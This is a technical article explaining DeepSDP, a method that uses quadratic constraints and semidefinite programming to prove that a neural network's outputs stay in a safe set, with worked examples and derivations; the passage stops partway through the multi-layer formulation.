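# DeepSDP: certifying neural network output sets with quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

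## The verification problem and the mathematics it needs

DeepSDP is a method for proving that a neural network's outputs stay inside a chosen region for every input in a chosen set. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) introduced it in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. SDP stands for semidefinite programming, the kind of convex optimisation it uses to search for a proof. Testing cannot replace such a proof, because the input set is usually infinite and a search can miss a bad input. Defences against maliciously altered inputs have more than once looked good in tests and then failed against stronger attacks, as Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) note in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*.

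### The network, the input set and the safe set

A feedforward network with $L$ hidden layers computes its output $f(x)$ from an input $x$ by the recursion

$$x^0 = x,\qquad x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k)\quad (k = 0,\dots,L-1),\qquad f(x) = W^L x^L + b^L .$$

The matrices $W^k$ contain the weights and the vectors $b^k$ contain the biases, all fixed after training. The function $\phi$ applies the same scalar activation function to every coordinate. Each coordinate of $x^1,\dots,x^L$ is the output of one neuron, and the input to that neuron's activation function is called its pre-activation. Most of the theory concerns the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max(0,v)$.

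Let $X$ be the input set and $f(X)$ the set of all outputs that the network $f$ produces from inputs in $X$. The safe set $S$ contains the outputs that the user accepts, and the goal is to prove that $f(X)\subseteq S$. Often $S$ is an intersection of half-spaces $c_i^T y \le d_i$. The claim can then be proved one half-space at a time, by showing that the maximum of $c_i^T f(x)$ over $X$ is at most $d_i$.

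Take a classifier of handwritten digits. It receives 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, returns ten scores, and picks the digit with the highest score. Suppose it correctly reads an image $x^\star$ as a 7, and let every pixel move by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$. The input set is then the box

$$X = \{x : |x_j - x^\star_j| \le \epsilon \ \text{for every pixel } j\},$$

and the safe set consists of the score vectors in which 7 still wins, $y_7 \ge y_i$ for the nine other digits $i$. That makes nine half-spaces. For the rival digit 1, the vector $c$ has $+1$ in the place of digit 1, $-1$ in the place of digit 7 and zeros elsewhere, so $c^T f(x)$ is the lead of 1 over 7, and $d = 0$. If all nine maxima are negative, no change of this size alters the label. (A maximum of exactly zero would allow a tie.)

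### Why exact answers are expensive

Without activation functions, $f$ would be affine and each of these maximisations would be a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) identifies this as the easy case. ReLU makes the problem harder because each neuron can be either on, with output equal to its pre-activation, or off, with output zero. If the on-off pattern is fixed, the network is affine again and a linear program solves the maximisation, but $m$ neurons allow up to $2^m$ patterns.

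No known method avoids this growth in general. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input leads to an output in a given set, repairing gaps in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. A network is safe when no permitted input leads to an unsafe output, so verifying safety means showing that the answer to this decision problem is no for the set of unsafe outputs.

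*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why verification is difficult by reducing a satisfiability problem to computing the maximum output of a ReLU network. The problem is to decide whether all $m$ clauses of a logical formula can be satisfied together, where each clause requires at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true. For each clause, the network has three ReLUs that each contribute $1/3$ when their literal is true, and a fourth that subtracts the excess when more than one is true. Each clause therefore adds $1/3$ to the output if it is satisfied and nothing otherwise. Inputs may take any value between 0 and 1, but rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the network's maximum is $(m-u)/3$, where $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves violated. The formula is satisfiable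 exactly when this maximum equals $m/3$.

Soltanalian showed that verifying such networks can remain hard even when their weights are not perfectly aligned. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation $2^{-11}$ is added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time. The theorem is about the worst starting network, and it leaves open how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

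A network with $n_0$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons has at most on the order of $n^{L n_0}$ affine pieces. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed that going through these pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability problems like the one above need exponential time. They also proved that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Therefore, unless P = NP, no bound computable in polynomial time, including a semidefinite bound, can stay within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network.

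Exact verification can be easier in practice than the theorems suggest. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) exactly verified properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. This was feasible because many of those neurons were provably always on or always off over the whole input set and so needed no case distinction. For one digit classifier at $\epsilon = 0.1$, they found a misclassified perturbation for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others.

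Mixed-integer programming describes a neuron with pre-activation $v$ and output $z$ by the linear inequalities $z\ge 0$, $z \ge v$, $z \le ua$ and $z \le v - l(1-a)$. The variable $a$ must be 0 or 1, and the pre-activation bounds $l<0<u$ are computed beforehand. The solver branches on the values of $a$ and, given enough time, returns the exact answer.

The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers (2017) used in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, drops $a$ and keeps only

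$$z \ge 0,\qquad z \ge v,\qquad z \le \frac{u(v-l)}{u-l},$$

a triangle in the $(v,z)$ plane that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$. The whole problem becomes one linear program, whose maximum can only be larger than the network's.

Verifiers of this second kind, including DeepSDP, are sound but incomplete. They replace $f(X)$ with a larger set that is easier to handle, or equivalently compute some $d$ that is at least the true maximum of $c^T f(x)$. A small enough $d$ proves the safety claim, but if $d$ is too large the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unsafe or the bound may be loose. A sound method therefore never declares an unsafe network safe, but it may not reach a verdict, and when it fails it usually doesn't produce an input that violates the claim. The difference between the certified bound and the true maximum is called the relaxation gap, and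 an incomplete method's usefulness depends largely on how small this gap is on the networks people care about.

### Quadratic forms, semidefinite programs and weak duality

A quadratic form turns a vector $v$ into the number $v^T M v$ by means of a symmetric matrix $M$. If the last entry of $v$ is the constant 1, a single matrix can hold squares, linear terms and a constant:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^T \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -2\\ -2 & 4\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x\\ 1\end{bmatrix} = x^2 - 4x + 4 = (x-2)^2 .$$

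A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, when $v^T M v \ge 0$ for every $v$, or equivalently when it has no negative eigenvalues. It is enough to check vectors whose last entry is 1, because scaling and continuity extend the inequality to all others. The matrix above is positive semidefinite, with eigenvalues 0 and 5. Changing its 4 to a 3 gives the form $x^2-4x+3$, which equals $-1$ at $x=2$, so the new matrix is not positive semidefinite. $M$ is negative semidefinite, written $M \preceq 0$, when $-M$ is positive semidefinite.

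Now take a toy problem whose answer is obvious: maximise $x$ subject to $4 - x^2 \ge 0$. The maximum is 2. To prove an upper bound without solving the problem, attach a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the constraint and form the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda) = x + \lambda(4 - x^2).$$

The added term is nonnegative at every permitted $x$, so $\mathcal{L}(x,\lambda)\ge x$ there. For any $\lambda\ge 0$, the maximum of $\mathcal{L}$ over all real $x$, permitted or not, is therefore an upper bound on the answer, a property called weak duality. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the bound 4.25, $\lambda = 1/2$ gives 2.5, and $\lambda = 1/4$ gives 2, the exact answer.

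A number $d$ is a bound of this sort when $x + \lambda(4-x^2) - d \le 0$ for every real $x$. In matrix form the condition is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -\lambda & \tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12 & 4\lambda - d\end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The matrix's entries are affine in the unknowns $\lambda$ and $d$, so requiring it to be semidefinite is a linear matrix inequality. Minimising $d$ subject to this inequality is a semidefinite program. *Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996) defines the general problem as minimising a linear function of the unknowns, subject to a symmetric matrix with entries affine in them being positive semidefinite. The constraint is nonlinear but convex, so every local optimum is global. Linear programs are the special case in which all the matrices are diagonal.

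For the toy problem the program returns $\lambda = 1/4$ and $d = 2$, and the matrix is then minus one quarter of the one that gave $(x-2)^2$. Written out, the result is an identity that anyone can check by hand:

$$2 - x = \tfrac14\,(4-x^2) + \left(\tfrac{x}{2}-1\right)^2 .$$

Both terms on the right are nonnegative whenever $x^2\le 4$, so $x \le 2$. The multiplier $1/4$ is the certificate. A DeepSDP certificate works the same way, but with many more multipliers applied to quadratic inequalities that describe the input set and the activation functions.

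The method does not always reach the true value. For example, the maximum of $x$ subject to $x^2 = 1$ and $x \le 1/2$ is $-1$, because only $x = -1$ satisfies both conditions. The Lagrangian is $x + \mu(1-x^2) + \lambda(\tfrac12 - x)$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\mu$ can have either sign because it belongs to an equation. If $\mu$ is negative, the Lagrangian has no upper limit. If $\mu \ge 0$, its value at $x = 1/2$ is at least $1/2$, so no choice of multipliers gives a bound below $1/2$. Setting $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ gives exactly $1/2$, so the relaxation gap is 1.5. The gap arises because the permitted set is not convex, and a network with ReLUs has many nonconvex constraints.

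A semidefinite program also has a dual of its own, which is again a semidefinite program. For the first toy problem the dual introduces a new unknown $X$ in place of $x^2$ and maximises $x$ subject to

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} X & x\\ x & 1\end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,\qquad X \le 4 .$$

The trace of the product of a negative semidefinite matrix and a positive semidefinite matrix is never positive. Applied to the earlier matrix and $G$, this gives $x + \lambda(4 - X) \le d$ and hence $x \le d$, which is weak duality again. Both programs have the value 2 here. In general the two optimal values can differ, as Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) stress in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, and the difference is the duality gap. This gap is separate from the relaxation gap, since both programs can have the same optimal value and that value can still differ from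 the network's true maximum.

By weak duality, any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality give a valid bound, even if they are not optimal. Dathathri and colleagues point out that a solver can therefore stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

### Where the two methods came from

By 2018, linear relaxations could certify networks trained to be easy to certify, but did badly on most others. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attributed part of this weakness to the triangle relaxation's treating each neuron separately. Their example, with $\epsilon = 1$, has two inputs between $-1$ and $1$ and two neurons, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The true maximum of $z_1+z_2$ is 2. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, because at $x = (1,0)$ it lets each neuron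 output 1.5 when the real value is 1. Their own relaxation replaces all products of inputs and activations with the entries of one positive semidefinite matrix. This constrains the neurons jointly and gives a bound of $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$.

The difference was large on real networks as well. They took a digit classifier with three hidden layers, trained to resist attacks but not to be certifiable, and ran both relaxations on 1,000 test images at $\epsilon = 0.1$. With pre-activation bounds from simple interval arithmetic, the linear program certified none of the images and the semidefinite program certified 82%. An attack succeeded on 9%, which left another 9% undecided. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program.

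Fazlyab and colleagues first posted DeepSDP in March 2019, drawing on robust control, a field of control engineering that studies systems with a component that is nonlinear, varies over time or is only partly known. Engineers describe such a component by quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, then prove that the system is stable for every component that satisfies them. Fazlyab and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks by replacing the activation functions with quadratic inequalities. This step does not require ReLUs, so the method also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. They combined the inequalities using the Lagrangian argument above, weighting them with multipliers and adding them up, which control engineers call the S-procedure. Azuma and colleagues therefore treat DeepSDP as the dual of a semidefinite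 relaxation of the kind Raghunathan and colleagues had proposed, although the two original papers used different lists of inequalities.

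## Quadratic inequalities for the input set, the activations and the safe set

DeepSDP can use only those facts about a network that take the form of quadratic inequalities. Three symmetric matrices hold them: $P$ for the input set, $Q$ for the activation functions and $S$ for the safe set. The condition on $P$ is

$$\begin{bmatrix} x\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^T P \begin{bmatrix} x\\ 1\end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } x\in X .$$

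If $P_1$ and $P_2$ both satisfy the inequality for every $x$ in $X$, so does $\theta_1P_1+\theta_2P_2$ for any nonnegative $\theta_1,\theta_2$. The valid matrices therefore form a convex cone, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by nonnegative numbers. In practice one lists a few inequalities, writes a matrix for each and works with the smaller cone of weighted sums of these matrices. The solver computes the weights, which are called multipliers. A positive semidefinite $P$ gives no information about $X$, because it satisfies the inequality at every $x$, inside $X$ or not.

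### The input set

A coordinate $x_i$ lies between $\underline{x}_i$ and $\bar{x}_i$ exactly when $(x_i-\underline{x}_i)(\bar{x}_i-x_i)\ge 0$, since the two factors cannot both be negative. Multiplying by $2\gamma_i$ with $\gamma_i\ge 0$ and adding over all coordinates gives the matrix for a box,

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} -2\Gamma & \Gamma(\underline{x}+\bar{x})\\ (\underline{x}+\bar{x})^T\Gamma & -2\,\underline{x}^T\Gamma\bar{x}\end{bmatrix},\qquad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma).$$

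For a pixel of brightness 0.5 that may change by up to 0.1, the inequality is $-x^2+x-0.24\ge 0$. The digit classifier needs 784 multipliers, one per pixel. One could also multiply bounds on different pixels, as in $(x_i-\underline{x}_i)(x_j-\underline{x}_j)\ge 0$, which would raise the number of products to 1,228,528. Fazlyab and colleagues found in their experiments that the additional products did not tighten the bound.

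An ellipsoid $\{x : \|Ax+b\|_2\le 1\}$ is already a quadratic inequality, $1-(Ax+b)^T(Ax+b)\ge 0$, so one multiplier $\mu\ge 0$ is enough:

$$P = \mu\begin{bmatrix} -A^TA & -A^Tb\\ -b^TA & 1-b^Tb\end{bmatrix}.$$

In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) use an ellipsoid as the input set for a random input with known mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in $n_0$ dimensions. Whatever its distribution, the input lies in the ellipsoid $(x-m)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-m)\le n_0/(1-p)$ with probability at least $p$. If the network is safe on this ellipsoid, it is safe with at least that probability. For two inputs and $p=0.95$, the right-hand side is 40, whereas about 6 is enough if the input is Gaussian.

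For a polytope $\{x: Hx\le h\}$, the residuals $H_i^Tx-h_i$ are all nonpositive, so the product of any two is nonnegative. Weighting the products with a symmetric matrix $\Gamma$ that has nonnegative entries and a zero diagonal gives

$$P=\begin{bmatrix} H^T\Gamma H & -H^T\Gamma h\\ -h^T\Gamma H & h^T\Gamma h\end{bmatrix}.$$

The products are also nonnegative when all the residuals are positive. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore require that no point lies outside every half-space, which is always true of a nonempty bounded polytope.

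A zonotope is the image of the unit cube $0\le\xi_i\le 1$ under the map $\xi\mapsto x_c+A\xi$. A matrix $P$ is valid for it if there is some $\gamma\ge 0$ such that the quadratic form, with $x=x_c+A\xi$ substituted, is at least $2\sum_i\gamma_i\xi_i(1-\xi_i)$ for all $\xi$. This condition is a linear matrix inequality. A simpler option is to treat $\xi$ as the input and absorb the map into the first layer's weights and biases, so that the input set becomes a box.

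### The safe set

The matrix $S$ acts on the input, the output and the constant together. For the half-space $c^Tf(x)\le d$ it is

$$S=\begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&c\\ 0&c^T&-2d\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix} x\\ f(x)\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^T S\begin{bmatrix} x\\ f(x)\\ 1\end{bmatrix}=2\,(c^Tf(x)-d).$$

The sign convention is the opposite of the one for $P$. The form must be at most zero on safe outputs because this is the inequality to be proved. Positive multiples of $S$ describe the same half-space, so they also form a cone, but fixing the scale at 1 lets $d$ appear directly as the bound.

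Since $S$ also has rows for the input, a specification can compare the output with the input. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) gives the example $\|f(x)\|_2\le\kappa\|x\|_2$, which limits how much the network amplifies its input. Squaring both sides gives a block-diagonal $S$ with blocks $-\kappa^2I$, $I$ and 0.

### An exact description of the ReLU

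From here on, $z$ is a neuron's pre-activation and $y$ its output. The ReLU $y=\max(0,z)$ is equivalent to three conditions:

$$y(y-z)=0,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z .$$

The equation holds only if $y=0$ or $y=z$. If $y=0$, the condition $y\ge z$ gives $z\le 0$, and if $y=z$, the condition $y\ge 0$ gives $z\ge 0$. In both cases $y$ is the larger of 0 and $z$. The same argument covers the leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative $z$ is a small positive number instead of 0.

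Give the equation a multiplier $\lambda$ of either sign, $y\ge z$ a multiplier $\nu\ge 0$ and $y\ge 0$ a multiplier $\eta\ge 0$. Every input-output pair of the ReLU then satisfies

$$-2\lambda\,y(y-z)+2\nu(y-z)+2\eta y\ \ge 0 .$$

Reading off the coefficients of $zy$, $y^2$, $z$ and $y$ gives the matrix for one neuron, acting on the vector $(z,y,1)$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0&\lambda&-\nu\\ \lambda&-2\lambda&\nu+\eta\\ -\nu&\nu+\eta&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

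Azuma and colleagues restrict $\lambda$ to nonnegative values, which is sound but makes the cone smaller. A positive $\lambda$ uses $y(y-z)\le 0$, and a negative one uses $y(y-z)\ge 0$, the product of $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge z$. The two linear inequalities imply this product at every actual point, but adding them with fixed weights cannot produce it, so it helps to include the product separately.

### Coupling two neurons

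Two neurons with the same activation function give two points $(z_i,y_i)$ and $(z_j,y_j)$ on one curve. Suppose every chord of the curve has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $z_i\ne z_j$, then $y_i-y_j=s(z_i-z_j)$ for some $s$ in that range, and therefore

$$\bigl(y_i-y_j-\alpha(z_i-z_j)\bigr)\bigl(y_i-y_j-\beta(z_i-z_j)\bigr)=(s-\alpha)(s-\beta)(z_i-z_j)^2\le 0 .$$

If $z_i=z_j$, then $y_i=y_j$ and the left side is zero. This is the pairwise slope constraint. The ReLU has $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, which gives

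$$(y_i-y_j)\bigl(y_i-y_j-(z_i-z_j)\bigr)\le 0 .$$

With pre-activations 2 and $-1$, for example, the outputs are 2 and 0 and the product is $2\cdot(2-3)=-2$.

The derivation requires only that both points lie on the same curve, so the neurons can be in different layers, and one can even feed into the other, as long as those layers share an activation function. Fazlyab and colleagues compare the network to a dynamical system that applies the same nonlinearity at every step, with the layer number as time. A network with $n$ hidden neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ such constraints, or 44,850 for 300 neurons. In their tests, only the constraints between layers tightened the bounds.

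For the ReLU, expanding the product and using $y_i^2=y_iz_i$ and $y_j^2=y_jz_j$ turns the constraint into

$$y_i(y_j-z_j)+y_j(y_i-z_i)\ge 0 .$$

Both terms are products of nonnegative numbers, so every point that satisfies the single-neuron conditions also satisfies this constraint. The constraint can still improve the bound because it contains cross terms such as $y_iz_j$, which no weighted sum of single-neuron inequalities contains. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) builds a larger family of constraints by multiplying the inequalities $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge z$ across different neurons.

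*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) describes every quadratic form in $(z,y)$ that is nonnegative for all ReLU pairs. It gives one condition for each of the $2^n$ on-off patterns, and each condition requires a matrix to be copositive, meaning that its quadratic form is nonnegative on vectors with nonnegative entries. These conditions require a lot of computation, so practical methods, including DeepSDP, use smaller families of constraints.

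Let $e_i$ be the $i$-th unit vector and collect the pair multipliers $\lambda_{ij}\ge 0$ in the matrix $T=\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^T$. Stack the $n$ pre-activations into a vector $z$ and the outputs into $y$. The matrix for all the neurons together, acting on $(z,y,1)$, is then

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix} 0&\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+T&-\nu\\ \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+T&-2(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+T)&\nu+\eta\\ -\nu^T&(\nu+\eta)^T&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

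The pairwise coupling does not generally hold for the changes in $z$ and $y$ between two inputs. LipSDP, a related method, compares a network's responses to two inputs to bound its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Its original version, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), applied the coupling to these changes. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) disproved this with two ReLUs whose pre-activations move from $(-1.5,0)$ to $(0,1)$. The changes in $z$ are 1.5 and 1, and the changes in $y$ are 0 and 1. The coupling requires $(0-1)\bigl((0-1)-(1.5-1)\bigr)$ to be nonpositive, but it equals 1.5. The coupling fails because the two neurons start from different points of the ReLU, so their changes do not lie on a common curve.

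Xue and colleagues cite this counterexample as a reason to allow only a diagonal $T$ in DeepSDP as well, but it doesn't apply there. DeepSDP compares two neurons under a single input, and both points lie on the same ReLU curve.

### Using pre-activation bounds

The conditions so far hold for every real $z$. Over a limited input set many neurons stay on one side of zero, and cheap bounds can detect some of them. Interval propagation starts from the box $\underline{x}\le x\le\bar{x}$ and splits the weight matrix into its positive entries $W_+$ and its negative entries $W_-$. The pre-activations then lie between

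$$l=W_+\underline{x}+W_-\bar{x}+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad u=W_+\bar{x}+W_-\underline{x}+b .$$

The outputs lie between $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$, which form the box for the next layer. A neuron is active if $l_i\ge 0$, inactive if $u_i<0$, and undecided otherwise.

Take two inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 and three neurons with pre-activations $z_1=x_1+x_2$, $z_2=x_1-x_2$ and $z_3=1-x_1-x_2$. Their intervals are $[1.8,2.2]$, $[-0.2,0.2]$ and $[-1.2,-0.8]$, so the first neuron is active, the second undecided and the third inactive. A neuron in the next layer has $z_4=y_1-2y_2-1.5$. Interval propagation gives it the range $[-0.1,0.7]$, which makes it undecided, but its true range is $[0.1,0.7]$, so it is always active. The interval calculation combines the smallest $y_1$ with the largest $y_2$, although no input produces both. Treating an active neuron as undecided is sound, but it makes the constraints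 weaker than they could be.

For an active neuron, $y\ge z$ becomes the equation $y=z$, so its multiplier $\nu_i$ may take either sign. For an inactive neuron, $y=0$, so $\eta_i$ may take either sign. If two neurons are both active or both inactive, the chord between their points has slope 1 or 0, respectively. The pairwise slope constraint then holds with equality, and $\lambda_{ij}$ may also take either sign. Fazlyab and colleagues also replace the quadratic equation $y(y-z)=0$ with $(y-z)^2=0$ for active neurons and $y^2=0$ for inactive ones, although such equations can make the program harder to solve numerically.

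| Neuron or pair | Quadratic condition | Multipliers free in sign | Multipliers that stay nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active neuron | $(y_i-z_i)^2=0$ | $\lambda_i,\ \nu_i$ | $\eta_i$ |
| Inactive neuron | $y_i^2=0$ | $\lambda_i,\ \eta_i$ | $\nu_i$ |
| Undecided neuron | $y_i(y_i-z_i)=0$ | $\lambda_i$ | $\nu_i,\ \eta_i$ |
| Both active or both inactive | slope constraint with equality | $\lambda_{ij}$ | none |
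| Any other pair | slope constraint | none | $\lambda_{ij}$ |

All three quadratic equations have the form $(y_i-\alpha_iz_i)(y_i-\beta_iz_i)=0$, where $(\alpha_i,\beta_i)$ is $(1,1)$ for an active neuron, $(0,0)$ for an inactive one and $(0,1)$ for an undecided one. Multiplying by $-2\lambda_i$ and adding the pair terms gives the blocks

$$\begin{aligned}Q_{11}&=-2\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_i\beta_i\lambda_i),\\ Q_{12}&=\mathrm{diag}\bigl((\alpha_i+\beta_i)\lambda_i\bigr)+T,\\ Q_{22}&=-2\,(\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+T).\end{aligned}$$

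The linear terms stay as they were.

In the DeepSDP preprint, Fazlyab and colleagues omit a term from $Q_{22}$ in Lemma 4, the version with bounds. They print $Q_{22}=-2T$, but their derivation also requires $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$. Because $\lambda_i$ may be negative, a program that uses the printed block could certify an unsafe network. For example, with a single undecided neuron and $\nu=\eta=0$, the printed matrix gives the form $2\lambda zy$. At the ReLU point $z=y=1$ with $\lambda=-1$, this equals $-2$, when it should be nonnegative. With the missing term restored, the form is $2\lambda zy-2\lambda y^2=0$.

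Bounds can also be added as separate quadratic inequalities. If a neuron's output lies between $\underline{y}_i$ and $\bar{y}_i$, then $(y_i-\underline{y}_i)(\bar{y}_i-y_i)\ge 0$, as for an input coordinate, and the same works for pre-activations. Xue and colleagues added such inequalities for the outputs of each layer. They looked for the smallest amplification factor $\kappa$ they could certify for networks that simulate a pole balancing on a cart. Without the added inequalities, the ReLU constraints were too weak to certify any value.

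### Smooth activation functions

The hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid satisfy no equation like $y(y-z)=0$. Instead, DeepSDP confines the point $(z,y)$ between two lines. A function lies in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ if

$$(y-\alpha z)(y-\beta z)\le 0,$$

which places $y$ between $\alpha z$ and $\beta z$. For $\tanh$ the sector $[0,1]$ is valid for every $z$, and pre-activation bounds narrow it. Suppose that $z$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The ratio $\tanh(z)/z$ falls from about 0.924 to about 0.603 over this interval, so after rounding outwards the sector is $[0.603,0.925]$. At $z=1$ it allows any $y$ from 0.603 to 0.925, whereas the original sector allows everything from 0 to 1. The true value is 0.762.

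A slope condition limits how fast the function can change. On the same interval the derivative of $\tanh$ lies between 0.180 and 0.787. Two neurons with pre-activations in this interval can use these numbers as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the pairwise slope constraint, where the general range for $\tanh$ is 0 to 1. The slope range also gives a sector through any known point of the curve. Through $z=1$, for example, it is

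$$\bigl(y-\tanh 1-0.180(z-1)\bigr)\bigl(y-\tanh 1-0.787(z-1)\bigr)\le 0 .$$

This fixes $y$ exactly at $z=1$. At $z=0.7$, the two sectors together restrict $y$ to the range from 0.525 to 0.648, which is a little over half as wide as the range from the sector through the origin alone. Fazlyab and colleagues recommend combining sectors at several points in this way.

The sigmoid equals $1/2$ at $z=0$, so its sector must pass through $(0,\tfrac12)$ rather than the origin. Pauli and colleagues note that its steepest slope is $1/4$. The DeepSDP preprint and *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* both use 1, which is a valid but looser limit. At $z=1$, where the sigmoid is 0.731, a slope limit of 1 allows $y$ to reach 1.5, while a limit of $1/4$ allows 0.75. If $z$ is known to lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the sector through $(0,\tfrac12)$ narrows the range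 of $y$ at $z=1$ to between 0.711 and 0.745.

Adding more sectors shrinks the region but never reduces it to the curve. No nontrivial polynomial equation in $z$ and $y$ holds along the graph of $\tanh$ or the sigmoid, so every nontrivial quadratic inequality that is valid on the curve is strict at all but finitely many of its points in a bounded interval. Near any point where a finite list of these inequalities is strict, they all hold slightly off the curve too. A certificate for a $\tanh$ network therefore also covers the other values of $y$ that the inequalities permit, and its bound can be no smaller than the worst output those values produce. The ReLU does not have this problem because its graph consists of pieces of two straight lines, which a quadratic equation can describe exactly.

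## The semidefinite feasibility problem and why it proves safety

$P$, $Q$ and $S$ act on different vectors, so we cannot add them directly. $P$ acts on the input and the constant 1, $Q$ on the pre-activations, the neuron outputs and 1, and $S$ on the input, the network's output and 1. But the pre-activations and the network's output are affine functions of the input and the neuron outputs, so we can write all three quadratic forms in terms of one vector containing the input, the neuron outputs and 1.

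### One hidden layer

Let $z=W^0x+b^0$ be the pre-activations, $y=\phi(z)$ the neuron outputs and $f(x)=W^1y+b^1$ the network's output. The shared vector is $v=(x,y,1)$. Constant matrices turn it into the three vectors on which $P$, $Q$ and $S$ act:

$$\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}I&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{R_{\rm in}}v,\qquad
\begin{bmatrix}z\\y\\1\end{bmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}W^0&0&b^0\\0&I&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{R_{\rm mid}}v,\qquad
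\begin{bmatrix}x\\f(x)\\1\end{bmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}I&0&0\\0&W^1&b^1\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}}_{R_{\rm out}}v .$$

Substituting the first equation into the quadratic form of $P$ gives $v^TR_{\rm in}^TPR_{\rm in}v$, and the other two work the same way. Define

$$M_{\rm in}(P)=R_{\rm in}^TPR_{\rm in},\qquad M_{\rm mid}(Q)=R_{\rm mid}^TQR_{\rm mid},\qquad M_{\rm out}(S)=R_{\rm out}^TSR_{\rm out}.$$

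These matrices all have the same size, and the DeepSDP condition is

$$M_{\rm in}(P)+M_{\rm mid}(Q)+M_{\rm out}(S)\preceq 0 .$$

The property to be proved fixes $S$, and the trained network fixes the weights and biases. Only the multipliers inside $P$ and $Q$ are unknown, and they enter linearly, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality. This basic form has no objective to minimise, so any admissible multipliers that satisfy the inequality are enough to prove the property.

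For a box, ReLU neurons and a half-space $c^Tf(x)\le d$, the sum can be written out with the matrices from the previous section. With $D=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)+T$ it is

$$\begin{bmatrix}
-2\Gamma & (W^0)^TD & \Gamma(\underline{x}+\bar{x})-(W^0)^T\nu\\
\star & -2D & Db^0+\nu+\eta+(W^1)^Tc\\
\star & \star & -2\underline{x}^T\Gamma\bar{x}-2\nu^Tb^0+2c^Tb^1-2d
\end{bmatrix},$$

where the stars stand for the transposes of the blocks above the diagonal. The property appears only in the last row and column, through $c$ and $d$.

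A negative semidefinite matrix has no positive entry on its diagonal. If the program contains no pairwise slope constraints, then $T=0$ and the middle block is $-2\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$, so every $\lambda_i$ must be nonnegative even though it multiplies an equality constraint. The sign restriction that Azuma and colleagues impose therefore excludes no feasible solutions of such a program. $\lambda_i$ can be negative only when pairwise constraints, or extra inequalities bounding the neuron outputs, contribute to the same block.

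### Several hidden layers

For a deeper network, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the input and all the hidden layers into one vector $\mathbf{x}=(x^0,x^1,\dots,x^L)$. A selector matrix $E^k$, made of zeros and one identity block, picks out layer $k$, so that $x^k=E^k\mathbf{x}$. Two further matrices collect all the pre-activations and all the neuron outputs. With two hidden layers they are

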